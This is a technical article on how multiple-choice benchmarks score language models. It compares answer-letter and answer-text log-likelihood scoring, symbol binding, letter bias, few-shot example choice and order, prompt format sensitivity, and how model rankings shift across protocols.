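*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) made the main early case for scoring letters. Its main objection to text scoring is that the score mixes how good a string is as an answer with how natural it is as text. For example, if a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, the correct option may get a low probability just because it is in Shakespeare's English. Letter scoring also lets the model compare the options directly, and it needs fewer runs of the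 model.

They tested the complaint by either randomly capitalizing letters or inserting stray spaces in the answer options of three datasets. The model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. Text scores fell by an average of 12.4 points with the capitals and 10.3 with the spaces, while letter scores fell by 1.3 and 0.5. The changes made the options improbable as text but kept their meaning, so this is good evidence that text scores depend on surface form, at least for a model that can handle letters.

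### Symbol binding

Letter scoring depends on a skill that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding, the ability to tie each option to its label. They define it by whether the chosen answer stays the same when the options are reordered. A person who thinks pizza is the right answer will choose it whether it is labelled A or C. But when GPT-3 was given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it assigned the highest probability to "A", and it still did so after pizza and French beans swapped places.

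They measure the skill by giving the model each question with its options in every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options. They record which option the model chooses each time, whatever its letter, and calculate the share of orders in which it chose its most frequent option. The model's score is the average of this share over all questions. A model that sticks to one option for each question gets 100%, even if the option is wrong. A model that always answers "A" gets 25%, because each option is labeled A in 6 of the 24 orders.

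On 100 OpenBookQA questions, Codex and the largest version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored far higher than the other models. GPT-3 scored about half as much as those two. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller InstructGPT model both scored close to 25%. Solved examples in the prompt raised every model's score.

This explains how a model can favour the right answer and still score at chance. As a rough model, suppose that it can identify the right option for a share k of the questions, that it manages to connect option and letter for a share b, and that otherwise its letter is right a quarter of the time. Its letter score is then about

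b × k + (1 − b) × 25%

If two models have k at 60% and 80% and both have b at 100%, letter scoring shows the full 20-point gap. If both have b at 10%, they score 28.5% and 30.5%, a gap of 2 points. At b = 0, both score 25% regardless of k.

Results for GPT-3 and InstructGPT show that b and k can vary separately in real models. On OpenBookQA with five examples, text scoring with PMI gave GPT-3 57.4% and the larger InstructGPT 58.4%. Letter scoring gave them 41.4% and 77.4%. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, so most of the knowledge in both models came from the same text. The extra training raised the text score by one point and the letter score by 36 points.

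It is less clear what produces the skill. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps, because predicting code means keeping track of which name or index belongs to which item. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2. They think model size may matter too, but later results on small models suggest that it matters less than it seemed in 2022.

### Letter bias and position bias

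A model that can't match letters to options may give the highest probability to the same letter on nearly every question. Gu and colleagues note that weaker models in particular can strongly prefer one label, such as B. If that label is B, the model's score is the share of questions whose correct answer is B. Most benchmarks spread the correct answers about evenly over the letters, so the score comes out near chance and doesn't reveal the bias.

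The bias shows up when evaluators split the score by correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using the records of 1,348 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On one task, two models made from Mistral 7B by different training methods got 109 and 113 of the 250 questions right, but one was about 30 points better where the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better where it was C. On another task, whose answers are "Yes" or "No", a 27-billion-parameter model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. A model would produce this pattern by answering "Yes" every time, though the overall accuracy of 49% looks like guessing.

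A preference for the letter A is hard to distinguish from a preference for the first option, because the first option nearly always has the letter A. An evaluator can separate the two by changing the letters but not the order, so that iron goes from B to C but stays second in the list. Luo and colleagues did this for 18 models and 2,399 questions from four difficult benchmarks. The models kept the same option in 57.3% of the 43,182 pairs of choices, the same letter in 18.9%, and neither in 23.9%. Fifteen of the 18 models kept the option more often than the letter.

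So attachment to a letter cannot be the main cause of these choices. Attachment to a position still could be, because the options stayed in the same order and a model that always picks the second one would count as keeping its option every time. The study also provides little evidence about weak base models, because 17 of its 18 models had instruction training.

Luo and colleagues compared three layouts that list the options, using the same models for each: the hybrid without letters, the hybrid with letters, and letter scoring. They measured how strongly questions that the same models tend to get right also share a correct position or letter, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With the prompt held fixed, switching from scoring the text to scoring the letter raised this measure by 0.063 among 17 of the models (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Printing the letters while still scoring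 the text changed it by −0.019, with an interval that includes zero. The dependence on the answer key therefore seems to come from scoring the letters rather than displaying them. However, they scored the text by raw summed log-likelihoods, so the comparison also includes the effects of answer length.

One remedy for letter bias is to run each question several times, shifting the options one place each time, and add up the probabilities that each option receives. Every option then gets every letter once, so a constant preference for one letter cancels out. Robinson and colleagues mention that the developers of Atlas, a model that consults retrieved documents, did this on MMLU. Letter scoring then loses its computational advantage, since four options again need four runs. Gu and colleagues considered this method and decided that the gain in robustness was too small to justify the extra computation.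 It also can't help a model with no symbol binding, because nothing is left to measure once the letter preference cancels out.

### When the skill appears in training

Gu and colleagues scored successive training checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU's validation questions, using both the answer text and the answer letter. The text score rose above chance early on, while the letter score stayed at chance, 25%. The letter score began to climb after about 400 billion training tokens and overtook the text score, which had levelled off. On the test questions, the finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with text.

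The jump in the letter score at 400 billion tokens came mostly from the model becoming able to use the letter format. A developer who watched only that score would mistake the jump for a sudden gain in knowledge.

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), from TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that develops the Falcon models, describes the same problem in smaller models. TII co-organised a competition to design tests that work early in training, and supplied models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. During the first 200 billion tokens of training, MMLU scores based on answer letters stayed around 25%, and the larger models did not reliably score above the smaller ones. Scoring the same questions on the answer text produced clear learning curves at all three sizes. It also distinguished a 1-billion-parameter model trained on science-heavy text from one trained only on web pages, so the text score partly reflected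 subject matter and not only fluency.

The 400-billion-token threshold comes from one model on one benchmark, and not every model crosses it. The original OLMo-7B, an earlier model of the same size, finished training at 28.3% on MMLU with letter scoring. Its successor scored 54.4%, 26 points higher, and the Allen Institute put a 24-point improvement on MMLU in the title of its announcement. With text scoring, the gain on MMLU is only 1.9 points, from 40.5% to 42.4%. The difference is larger on CommonsenseQA, where the letter score rose from 20.8% to 85.8% while the text score fell from 70.8% to 70.4%.

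The newer model has learned more than a trick, because scoring 85.8% on letters requires picking the right option for most of the questions, including many that it gets wrong with text scoring. Still, its score is higher than the 83.2% of Llama3-70B, a model ten times its size that beats it by a wide margin on most of the other tests. One possible reason is that the newer model's training text contained many questions in this layout, though we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

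### Models that text scoring cannot separate

The two methods fail at opposite ends of the scale. The table gives five-shot results from Gu and colleagues for 7 of their 15 base models, on ARC-Challenge and averaged over BoolQ and the nine benchmarks introduced earlier.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, text | ARC-Challenge, letters | Ten benchmarks, text | Ten benchmarks, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
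| Pythia-1B | 31.4% | 24.1% | 49.0% | 33.8% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3% | 50.6% | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7% | 27.2% | 66.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 54.2% | 52.6% | 68.8% | 55.7% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 51.2% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.1% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 69.0% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 87.9% |

Eight of the 15 models score between 24.1% and 28.1% on ARC-Challenge when scored on the answer's letter, so letter scoring can't rank them. When scored on the answer text, they range from 31.4% to 49.7%. Gu and colleagues call these the eight weakest models, although StableLM2-1.6B has a lower overall score than three of them and still reaches 50.6% with letters. Five of the eight have about 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as StableLM2-1.6B, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer by letter.

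Text scoring loses information about strong models. Llama3-70B gets 31.0% of ARC-Challenge wrong with text scoring and 6.3% wrong with letter scoring. Published scores show that text scoring can also hide a large gap between models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which used text scoring with 25 examples, put Llama2-13B at 59.4% and Llama3-8B at 60.2%. Meta's Llama 3 documentation, which used letter scoring with 25 examples, puts them at 67.6% and 78.6%. A report would label both sets of scores "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

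The ranking of OLMo-7B-0424 and Llama2-7B depends on whether they are scored on answer text or answer letters. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, Llama2-7B leads by 0.8 points on text, a gap small enough that a reader would call the models equal, and OLMo-7B-0424 leads by 13.2 points on letters. Llama2-7B has the higher text score on six of the ten, including ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, while OLMo-7B-0424 has the higher letter score on all ten.

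Text scores are useful for judging what the two models absorbed from their training text, since Llama2-7B's letter scores probably reflect both its knowledge and a partly developed ability to use the format. Letter scores are more relevant when choosing a model that will have to pick from lists. Gu and colleagues run both and report the better score for each model and benchmark.

### Newer models and the form of the question

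Lee and colleagues found that the move from text to letters as models improve is more complicated than the 2024 results could suggest. They studied 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Mistral families, half of them base models. The table shows the models' average scores with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Text | Letters | Letters minus text |
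|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7% | 69.4% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9% | 73.5% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6% | 89.1% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0% | 60.3% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% | −36.4 |

Scoring the letter works better on the five benchmarks that consist mostly of questions, and scoring the text works better on the three that consist of passages or goals to complete. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the items. Many exam questions make sense only with the options in view. One of their examples asks which item protects against chemical splashing and offers a compass, a hand lens, a microscope and safety goggles. Without the list, "gloves" would be a reasonable answer. Text scoring handles an option such as "none of the above" even worse, because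 the model doesn't see the other options, so the probability it assigns can't depend on whether they are wrong.

In HellaSwag, by contrast, each passage breaks off, often mid-sentence, and the correct ending continues it. Text scoring therefore matches the model's training, in which it predicted the next piece of text. Letter scoring interrupts the passage with a list of four labelled endings, and the model must then predict a letter.

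Weak symbol binding can't explain this pattern. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B scores 79.4% on ARC-Challenge letters, so it can tie options to labels, but it scores 25.2% on HellaSwag letters. The prompt may be part of the reason. In the HellaSwag layout that Lee and colleagues used, the list of options follows the unfinished passage and the prompt ends with "Completion:", with no instruction to choose. Gu and colleagues put "Choose the best continuation:" before the list. Solved examples narrow most of these gaps.

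The large advantage of letters in the upper half of the table is partly due to the text protocol, which used the per-token rule throughout. Among the 2024 models, PMI beats that rule by an average of about 10 points on OpenBookQA and 3 on ARC-Challenge, but gains of that size would close only a small part of the gap between letters and text on either benchmark.

Some small models now do well when scored on the answer's letter. On ARC-Challenge with five examples, Qwen3-0.6B-Base gets 66.3% with letter scoring and 40.7% with text scoring, while Llama-3.2-1B gets 34.4% and 37.3%. Qwen's lead is 3 points on text but 32 on letters. The 2024 finding that the smallest models need text scoring described the models of that time and does not hold for Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

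Gu and colleagues found that all 15 of their models did at least as well on HellaSwag with answer text as with letters, and they wondered whether stronger models would eventually do better with letters. Even Llama3-70B scored 89.5% with text and 89.1% with letters. In the five-shot results of Lee and colleagues, some much smaller models already do better with letters.

| Model | HellaSwag, text | HellaSwag, letters |
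|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.5% | 85.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the best of the five models on text and the second worst on letters. It leads Qwen3-4B-Base by 6 points on text but trails it by 26 on letters. Even Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is 15 points behind Llama on text, beats it on letters. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's preference depends heavily on the formats used for similar tasks in its training. That would fit the split between the two families, but they didn't examine the training data.

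### Choosing the format for each question

If the best format depends on the form of the question, choosing a format for each question might work better than using one for a whole benchmark. Lee and colleagues tried this by training a small language model, DeBERTaV3, to predict whether text or letters would suit a given question.

They trained one version on their own labels for 200 training questions per benchmark. They marked a question for text scoring if an option fitted into it to make a coherent statement, and for letter scoring if the options needed comparing. Averaged over the 22 models, this version did worse than using the better format for the whole benchmark, by 17.0 points on OpenBookQA and 7.9 on MMLU. Questions that look like sentences to complete often scored better with letters, which counts against a simple reading of the explanation based on question form.

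Lee and colleagues trained another version of the classifier on the models' behaviour. They ran the model on each training question in both formats. If only one format gave the right answer, and gave it a higher probability than the other format did, that format became the label. If both were right, they chose the format with the larger lead over the runner-up, provided the difference was at least 0.2. They dropped the remaining questions. This classifier beat the better single format by an average of 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag. It gained less than a point on the question benchmarks and lost 1.2 on MMLU.

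Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed formats underestimate what models can do, but there is a simpler explanation for the large gains. The classifier's input includes "the index of the answer" along with the question and the options. If this means the position of the correct answer, the classifier can exploit letter bias. Suppose a model answers "B" to every HellaSwag question under letter scoring. It is right whenever the answer is B, about a quarter of the time. A classifier that sees the index can send those questions to letter scoring and the rest to text scoring, so the combined accuracy would be 25% plus three quarters of the text accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options, it would be 50% plus half the text accuracy.

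| Model and benchmark | Text accuracy | Predicted from letter bias alone | Reported with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag | 62.7% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PIQA | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 78.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | 81.2% | 90.6% | 91.0% |

The predictions are within half a point of the reported scores in all four cases. Without examples, the two models' letter scores are between 25.1% and 25.2% on HellaSwag and between 49.1% and 51.6% on PIQA, which is what a model that always gives the same letter would get. The gains on these benchmarks may therefore come from the answer key rather than the questions. On Social IQA, which Lee and colleagues kept out of the classifier's training, the average gain was 0.07 points. Retraining the classifier without the index would show whether the gains come from the answer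 key.

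## What do the five examples do, and does it matter which five?

In Lee and colleagues' comparison of text and letter scoring, Qwen3-8B-Base got 29.2% on HellaSwag with letter scoring and no solved examples in the prompt, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With one example, it got 84.5%. A single passage with its correct ending can't teach a model much about everyday life, so the example must have clarified something about the task.

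### What an example can show

Solved examples show a base model what kind of text should follow, how long answers are, and how they are formatted. Under letter scoring, they also show that every answer is one of a few letters.

The five examples rarely supply facts that help with the test question. Those that Gu and colleagues use for ARC-Challenge ask about rubbing hands together, magnets on refrigerators, folds in sedimentary rock, the extinctions at the end of the Mesozoic era and the traits a dog inherits. The test question printed with them asks which way the wind is pushing a boat that travels northeast on a north-flowing current. The examples don't help with that, but they show that an answer is a short phrase, such as "the size of its appetite", with no explanation.

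In the rough model of letter scoring described earlier, examples can greatly raise b, the language model's success at connecting options to letters, but should barely change k, the share of questions it could answer.

Some single examples can also make a model perform worse than no example. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found this in its tests on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. However, the paper also cites earlier work suggesting that one example beats none even when its label is random, which would fit the idea that examples mainly convey the task.

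### Why the two scoring methods respond differently

Lee and colleagues ran each of their 22 models with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples. They drew the examples at random from questions outside the test set and averaged the results over five random seeds (numbers that fix a random draw). The table averages their scores over the eight base models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and scoring | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
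|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, text | 60.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| ARC-Easy, letters | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, text | 36.8% | 60.4% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, letters | 68.2% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| OpenBookQA, text | 42.3% | 42.4% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| OpenBookQA, letters | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
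| HellaSwag, text | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| HellaSwag, letters | 30.7% | 52.9% | 55.1% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| PIQA, text | 77.5% | 77.1% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| PIQA, letters | 58.5% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 75.1% |

Examples mostly help the format that suits the benchmark less. One example adds about 24 points to the text score on CommonsenseQA and 22 to the letter score on HellaSwag, while the score for the other format hardly changes on either benchmark.

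The prompts explain much of this. For text scoring on CommonsenseQA, Lee and colleagues gave the model only a question, such as "Unlike young people, older people can do what?", with no "Answer:" after it. A second question or a list of options could come next, and one solved example rules those out. The letter prompt for HellaSwag is also unclear because its final "Completion:" could be followed by a letter or an ending. It is clearer what should follow an unfinished passage under text scoring or an exam question with lettered options, so examples add little there.

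OpenBookQA is an exception, since its text score gains almost nothing from the first example and only 4 points from ten. Lee and colleagues corrected scores only for length, and examples probably do little to offset the rare wording of the correct answers.

Lee and colleagues conclude that examples narrow the gap between formats without closing it, and the averages mostly support this. On HellaSwag, letter scores with ten examples are still 15 points below text scores with no examples. On ARC-Easy, text scores with ten examples are still almost 10 points below letter scores with no examples. On CommonsenseQA, though, the two formats end up level. The HellaSwag average also combines very different models. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base score higher with letters than with text after a single example, while Llama-3.2-1B stays between 25% and 26% with letters however many examples it is given.

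Llama-3.2-1B also shows that examples can hurt. Its letter score on ARC-Easy falls from 67.4% with no examples to 46.0% with five and 37.9% with ten. On CommonsenseQA it falls from 51.7% to 29.6% with five. Its text score on ARC-Easy rises from 55.0% to 68.8% with five examples, so the better format for this model depends on the number of examples. The five-shot letter score alone would suggest that the model can barely use letters, although it does so fairly well without examples. The instruction-trained version changes little, scoring 75.3% with no examples and 74.1% with five. The base model's letter scores may fall because it copies the pattern of letters in the examples and neglects the question, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

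### Why five?

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper made it customary to put solved examples in the prompt. The number five probably owes more to MMLU, which came with five fixed examples for each subject. Gu and colleagues note that evaluators generally use those five, which makes MMLU results more reproducible than results on many other tasks. Their own standard uses five examples for every benchmark, partly to limit computation, since each extra example lengthens every prompt.

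The number of examples varied far more on other benchmarks. The first Open LLM Leaderboard used 25 for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande. HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project, used none for HellaSwag. The papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon reported ARC-Challenge scores with no examples.

These differences can matter. The Llama 2 paper and the leaderboard both report ARC-Challenge text scores, corrected for length in characters, for the same four models.

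| Model | Llama 2 paper, no examples | Leaderboard, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42.6% | 47.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 45.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 49.4% | 59.4% |

The leaderboard scores are 5 to 10 points higher, and the stronger models gain more. The examples may not account for the whole difference, because the two sources may also differ in prompt wording and code.

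Gu and colleagues say that using more than five examples generally makes no meaningful difference, citing the GPT-3 paper and a 2024 post by Databricks, a data and AI company. The text of the post is mainly about which benchmarks rank models correctly. Databricks researchers trained five models of 3 billion parameters on increasing amounts of text and checked whether scores rose with training. Some benchmarks put the five models in the right order with any number of examples, and others did so only with certain numbers. Scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, rose with training when the prompt had no examples and tended to fall when it had one. Databricks then chose a default number of examples separately for each benchmark whose ranking depended on that number.

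*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* provides more direct evidence. It tested every number of examples from 1 to 20, and most of the gain came within the first eight, after which scores rose only slightly. In Lee and colleagues' results, the average gain after five examples is also small, but some models gain more. Going from five examples to ten raises ARC-Challenge text scores by 3.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.4 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which cuts Qwen's lead from 8 points to 5. Five examples therefore provide most of the benefit, but moving from five to ten can still change the gap between two models by several points.

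### Which examples, and in what order?

Evaluators either fix the examples in advance or draw them at random. Gu and colleagues chose theirs by hand, reading each benchmark's training set in batches of ten from the beginning. They skipped ambiguous or inappropriate questions, looked for a range of topics, and avoided runs of the same answer letter. They then reordered the questions so that the first five covered the possible labels evenly. Without these checks, a random draw could produce four questions with the answer A and one with the answer B.

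Fixing the examples makes a score repeatable, but other differences in the protocol remain. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, by Mai and Liang, used the same five examples per subject for every model and compared the results with the scores the developers had published. For seven of the eight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the two scores were within 2 points. Mistral 7B scored 56.6% instead of the published 60.1%, which put it behind Phi-2, a model of 2.7 billion parameters that scored 58.4%. The models wrote out the answer letter, so these are not log-likelihood scores.

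*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the order of the examples can decide the result. It tested all 24 orders of four short film-review phrases labelled positive or negative, using four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 models of 2.7 and 175 billion. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on new phrases, and others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, a model gave far too many phrases the same label. Adding examples raised accuracy, but the variation between orders remained high.

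A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. The order that gave 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation of the 24 scores was only 0.05, so the two rankings of the orders were almost unrelated. Giving every model the same examples in the same order therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because that order may suit one of them better.

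These were old models, and the task had only two fixed labels. That makes it more like letter scoring than text scoring, where the answers differ from question to question and a model has no single label to favor every time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more recent measurements in *Order Matters*. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and scored every prompt on the same 500 questions. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores (the typical distance from the average) across orders of one set, and across sets in one order. The table gives the results in percentage points for models of up to 3 billion parameters, averaged over tasks.

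| Model | Same examples, different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, 2B | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reordering the examples changes the scores almost as much as replacing them. Across all the models tested, including larger ones, scores varied by an average of 2.0 points with the order and 2.3 with the choice of examples. In some families the smallest models vary most, but in Llama 3 the 8-billion-parameter model varied more than the 1-billion one.

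A standard deviation of 2 points is large compared with the gaps between many small models. Averaging over five independent draws reduces it to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues averaged over five seeds but published only the averages, so their tables don't show how much the draws differed.

Li and colleagues tested only one of the benchmarks discussed here, MMLU, and used eight examples. Averaged over models, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for the order of the examples and 2.1 points for the choice of examples. Part of this variation probably comes from the size of the test, because random changes on borderline questions don't fully average out over 500 questions. They didn't measure how much the choice of examples matters for text scoring on HellaSwag or PIQA. It may matter little, since text scores on those benchmarks barely change between no examples and ten.

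Li and colleagues also searched for good orders by scoring up to 128 of them on separate questions and keeping the best. On classification tasks, 16 to 32 orders were enough to get within 2% of the accuracy of the best order they tried. The best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average order on another set. A developer who searched this way for their own model but used a standard prompt for its competitors would give their own model an advantage.

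### Separators and wording

The same examples in the same order can still appear in different layouts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) varied only details that don't change the meaning, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the style of option labels. They tested Falcon-7B and Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, among other models, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with one or five examples.

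The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy on a task, across ten randomly drawn formats, had a median of 7.5 points and exceeded 70 on several tasks. In one case, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not eliminate these gaps.

The 7.5 points are the gap between the best and worst of ten formats, so they are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the range of ten draws would average about three standard deviations, so 7.5 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.4. By this rough calculation, a typical change of format matters about as much as a change of examples. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by probability, only 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more,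 compared with 24% when they checked the text the model wrote.

Changing the format also changed the rankings. When either Llama2-7B or Falcon-7B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. In 47% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so more test questions would not have settled which model was better.

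Sclar and colleagues also quote an anecdote from the researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who reported that labeling options "(A)" instead of "A" raised an unreleased model's MMLU score by 6 to 10 points when the score was in the 40s. A model at that level can probably answer by letter only part of the time, so a small change in layout may affect how often it succeeds. Letter scores would then be least stable for models that have only partly learned the skill, as many small models have.

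### A check with well-formed prompts

Gu and colleagues tested how much their own scores depend on such choices and found much smaller effects. They ran three variants of the standard prompt on five models (Pythia-1B, Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama3-8B) and three benchmarks (ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA). The first variant replaced "A." with "A)", added a line break before the answer line and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". The second replaced three of the five examples with new ones chosen by the same rules. The third combined all these changes.

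Averaging the original score with the three variants changed it by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than 1. The largest change was for Pythia-1B on OpenBookQA, from 40.4% to 39.0%. This understates the effect, because the average includes the original score. The three variants alone average 38.5%, and the one with all the changes scored 37.6%, 2.8 points below the original.

The order of the models hardly changed. On OpenBookQA and PIQA, the five models ranked in the same order with all four versions of the prompt. On ARC-Easy, Gemma2-2B led Llama2-7B by 0.3 points with the original prompt and trailed it with two of the variants. The other models were far enough apart that their order stayed the same in every version.

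These results are compatible with the large swings reported elsewhere because Gu and colleagues varied only well-formed prompts. Every variant had a natural layout and examples that covered the labels evenly, whereas the formats of Sclar and colleagues include labels such as "Passage::" and "Sentence[I]-". Gu and colleagues also take the higher of each model's text and letter scores, so a model's result seldom depends on a format it can barely use. They expect larger differences with unusual label symbols or with randomly drawn examples, which may contain errors or favour one letter. For random draws, the difference of about 2 points that Li and colleagues measured is a better guide than the 1.4 points from this check.

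## How far do rankings move when the protocol changes?

A change of protocol can move every score and barely change the ranking, as in the prompt check by Gu and colleagues. But switching from answer text to answer letters can give one of two evenly matched models a clear lead. The effect on the ranking depends on whether the change affects all models alike.

### When two models swap places

It helps to write the score of a model m under a protocol p as a sum of four parts:

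score(m, p) = overall average + model effect(m) + protocol effect(p) + interaction(m, p)

The model effect is how far a model scores above or below average across all the protocols considered. The protocol effect is how much easier or harder a protocol is for the average model. The interaction is how much a protocol raises or lowers a particular model's score beyond the other two effects.

Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same protocol removes the overall average and the protocol effect, so a protocol that adds ten points to every model can't change the order. Only the interaction between model and protocol can. Model B overtakes model A if B's gain from the switch exceeds A's gain by more than A's original lead.

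Giving every model the same prompt therefore only ensures that the protocol effect cancels.

Small models are prone to changing rank when the protocol changes. Their scores often differ by only a point or two, because many have similar size and training. Changing the protocol can also shift their scores by very different amounts, since some can answer by letter and others can't.

The model effect is an average over whichever protocols someone chose to include, so it doesn't measure true ability. Adding five more letter-based protocols would raise it for models that do well in that format. We can use the sum to explain why two rankings differ, but not to decide which one is right.

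### Kendall's tau

Researchers usually summarise the difference between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. Six models form 15 pairs. For each pair, the two rankings either agree on which model is better or disagree. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n models, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when the rankings disagree on as many pairs of models as they agree on. Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that 20% of the pairs changed order.

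Tau gives every swap the same weight, whether the two models are 0.1 or 10 points apart and whether they are at the top or bottom of the list. A low tau among closely matched models may therefore reflect little more than chance, and tau can be high even when the top-ranked model changes.

### Six models on ARC-Challenge

Gu and colleagues published enough detail to re-rank their models by hand. The table shows six base models from 2023 and 2024, all tested on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge with the same five examples. RedPajama-7B is short for RedPajama-INCITE-7B, from the company Together.

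| Model | Text, raw sums | Text, per token | Text, per character | Text, PMI | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 41.6% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| MPT-7B | 41.7% | 44.7% | 46.3% | 45.7% | 27.9% |
| OLMo-7B | 41.6% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 27.2% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 42.2% | 44.9% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| RedPajama-7B | 40.3% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 36.3% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 26.6% |

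StableLM2-1.6B, by far the smallest of the six models, ranks fourth when the log-likelihood of the answer text is normalized per character, third when it is normalized per token, second with PMI and first with raw sums. All four scores are five-shot and come from the same model and the same questions. When the models are scored on answer letters instead, it ranks first by more than 22 points.

Switching from per-character scoring to PMI raises the six models' scores by 2.1 points on average, which is the protocol effect. The interaction is the variation around that average, with individual changes ranging from −0.6 for MPT-7B to +5.1 for Pythia-6.7B. StableLM2-1.6B trails MPT-7B by 2.0 points under per-character scoring, but it gains 3.0, which is 3.6 more than MPT-7B, and overtakes it. Pythia-6.7B gains the most but stays last, because it started 4.0 points behind RedPajama-7B and makes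 up only 3.3. Three of the 15 pairs change order (MPT-7B and OLMo-7B, StableLM2-1.6B and MPT-7B, and StableLM2-1.6B and OLMo-7B), so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

The per-character and letter rankings order 7 pairs of models the same way and 7 the opposite way, with one pair tied, so tau is exactly 0. This is weak evidence that the rankings are unrelated, because only StableLM2-1.6B can answer by letter. The other five models score near chance, so their order in the letter ranking means almost nothing.

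The raw-sum column needs similar care. StableLM2-1.6B leads there, but the top four models lie within 0.6 points of each other, or seven questions.

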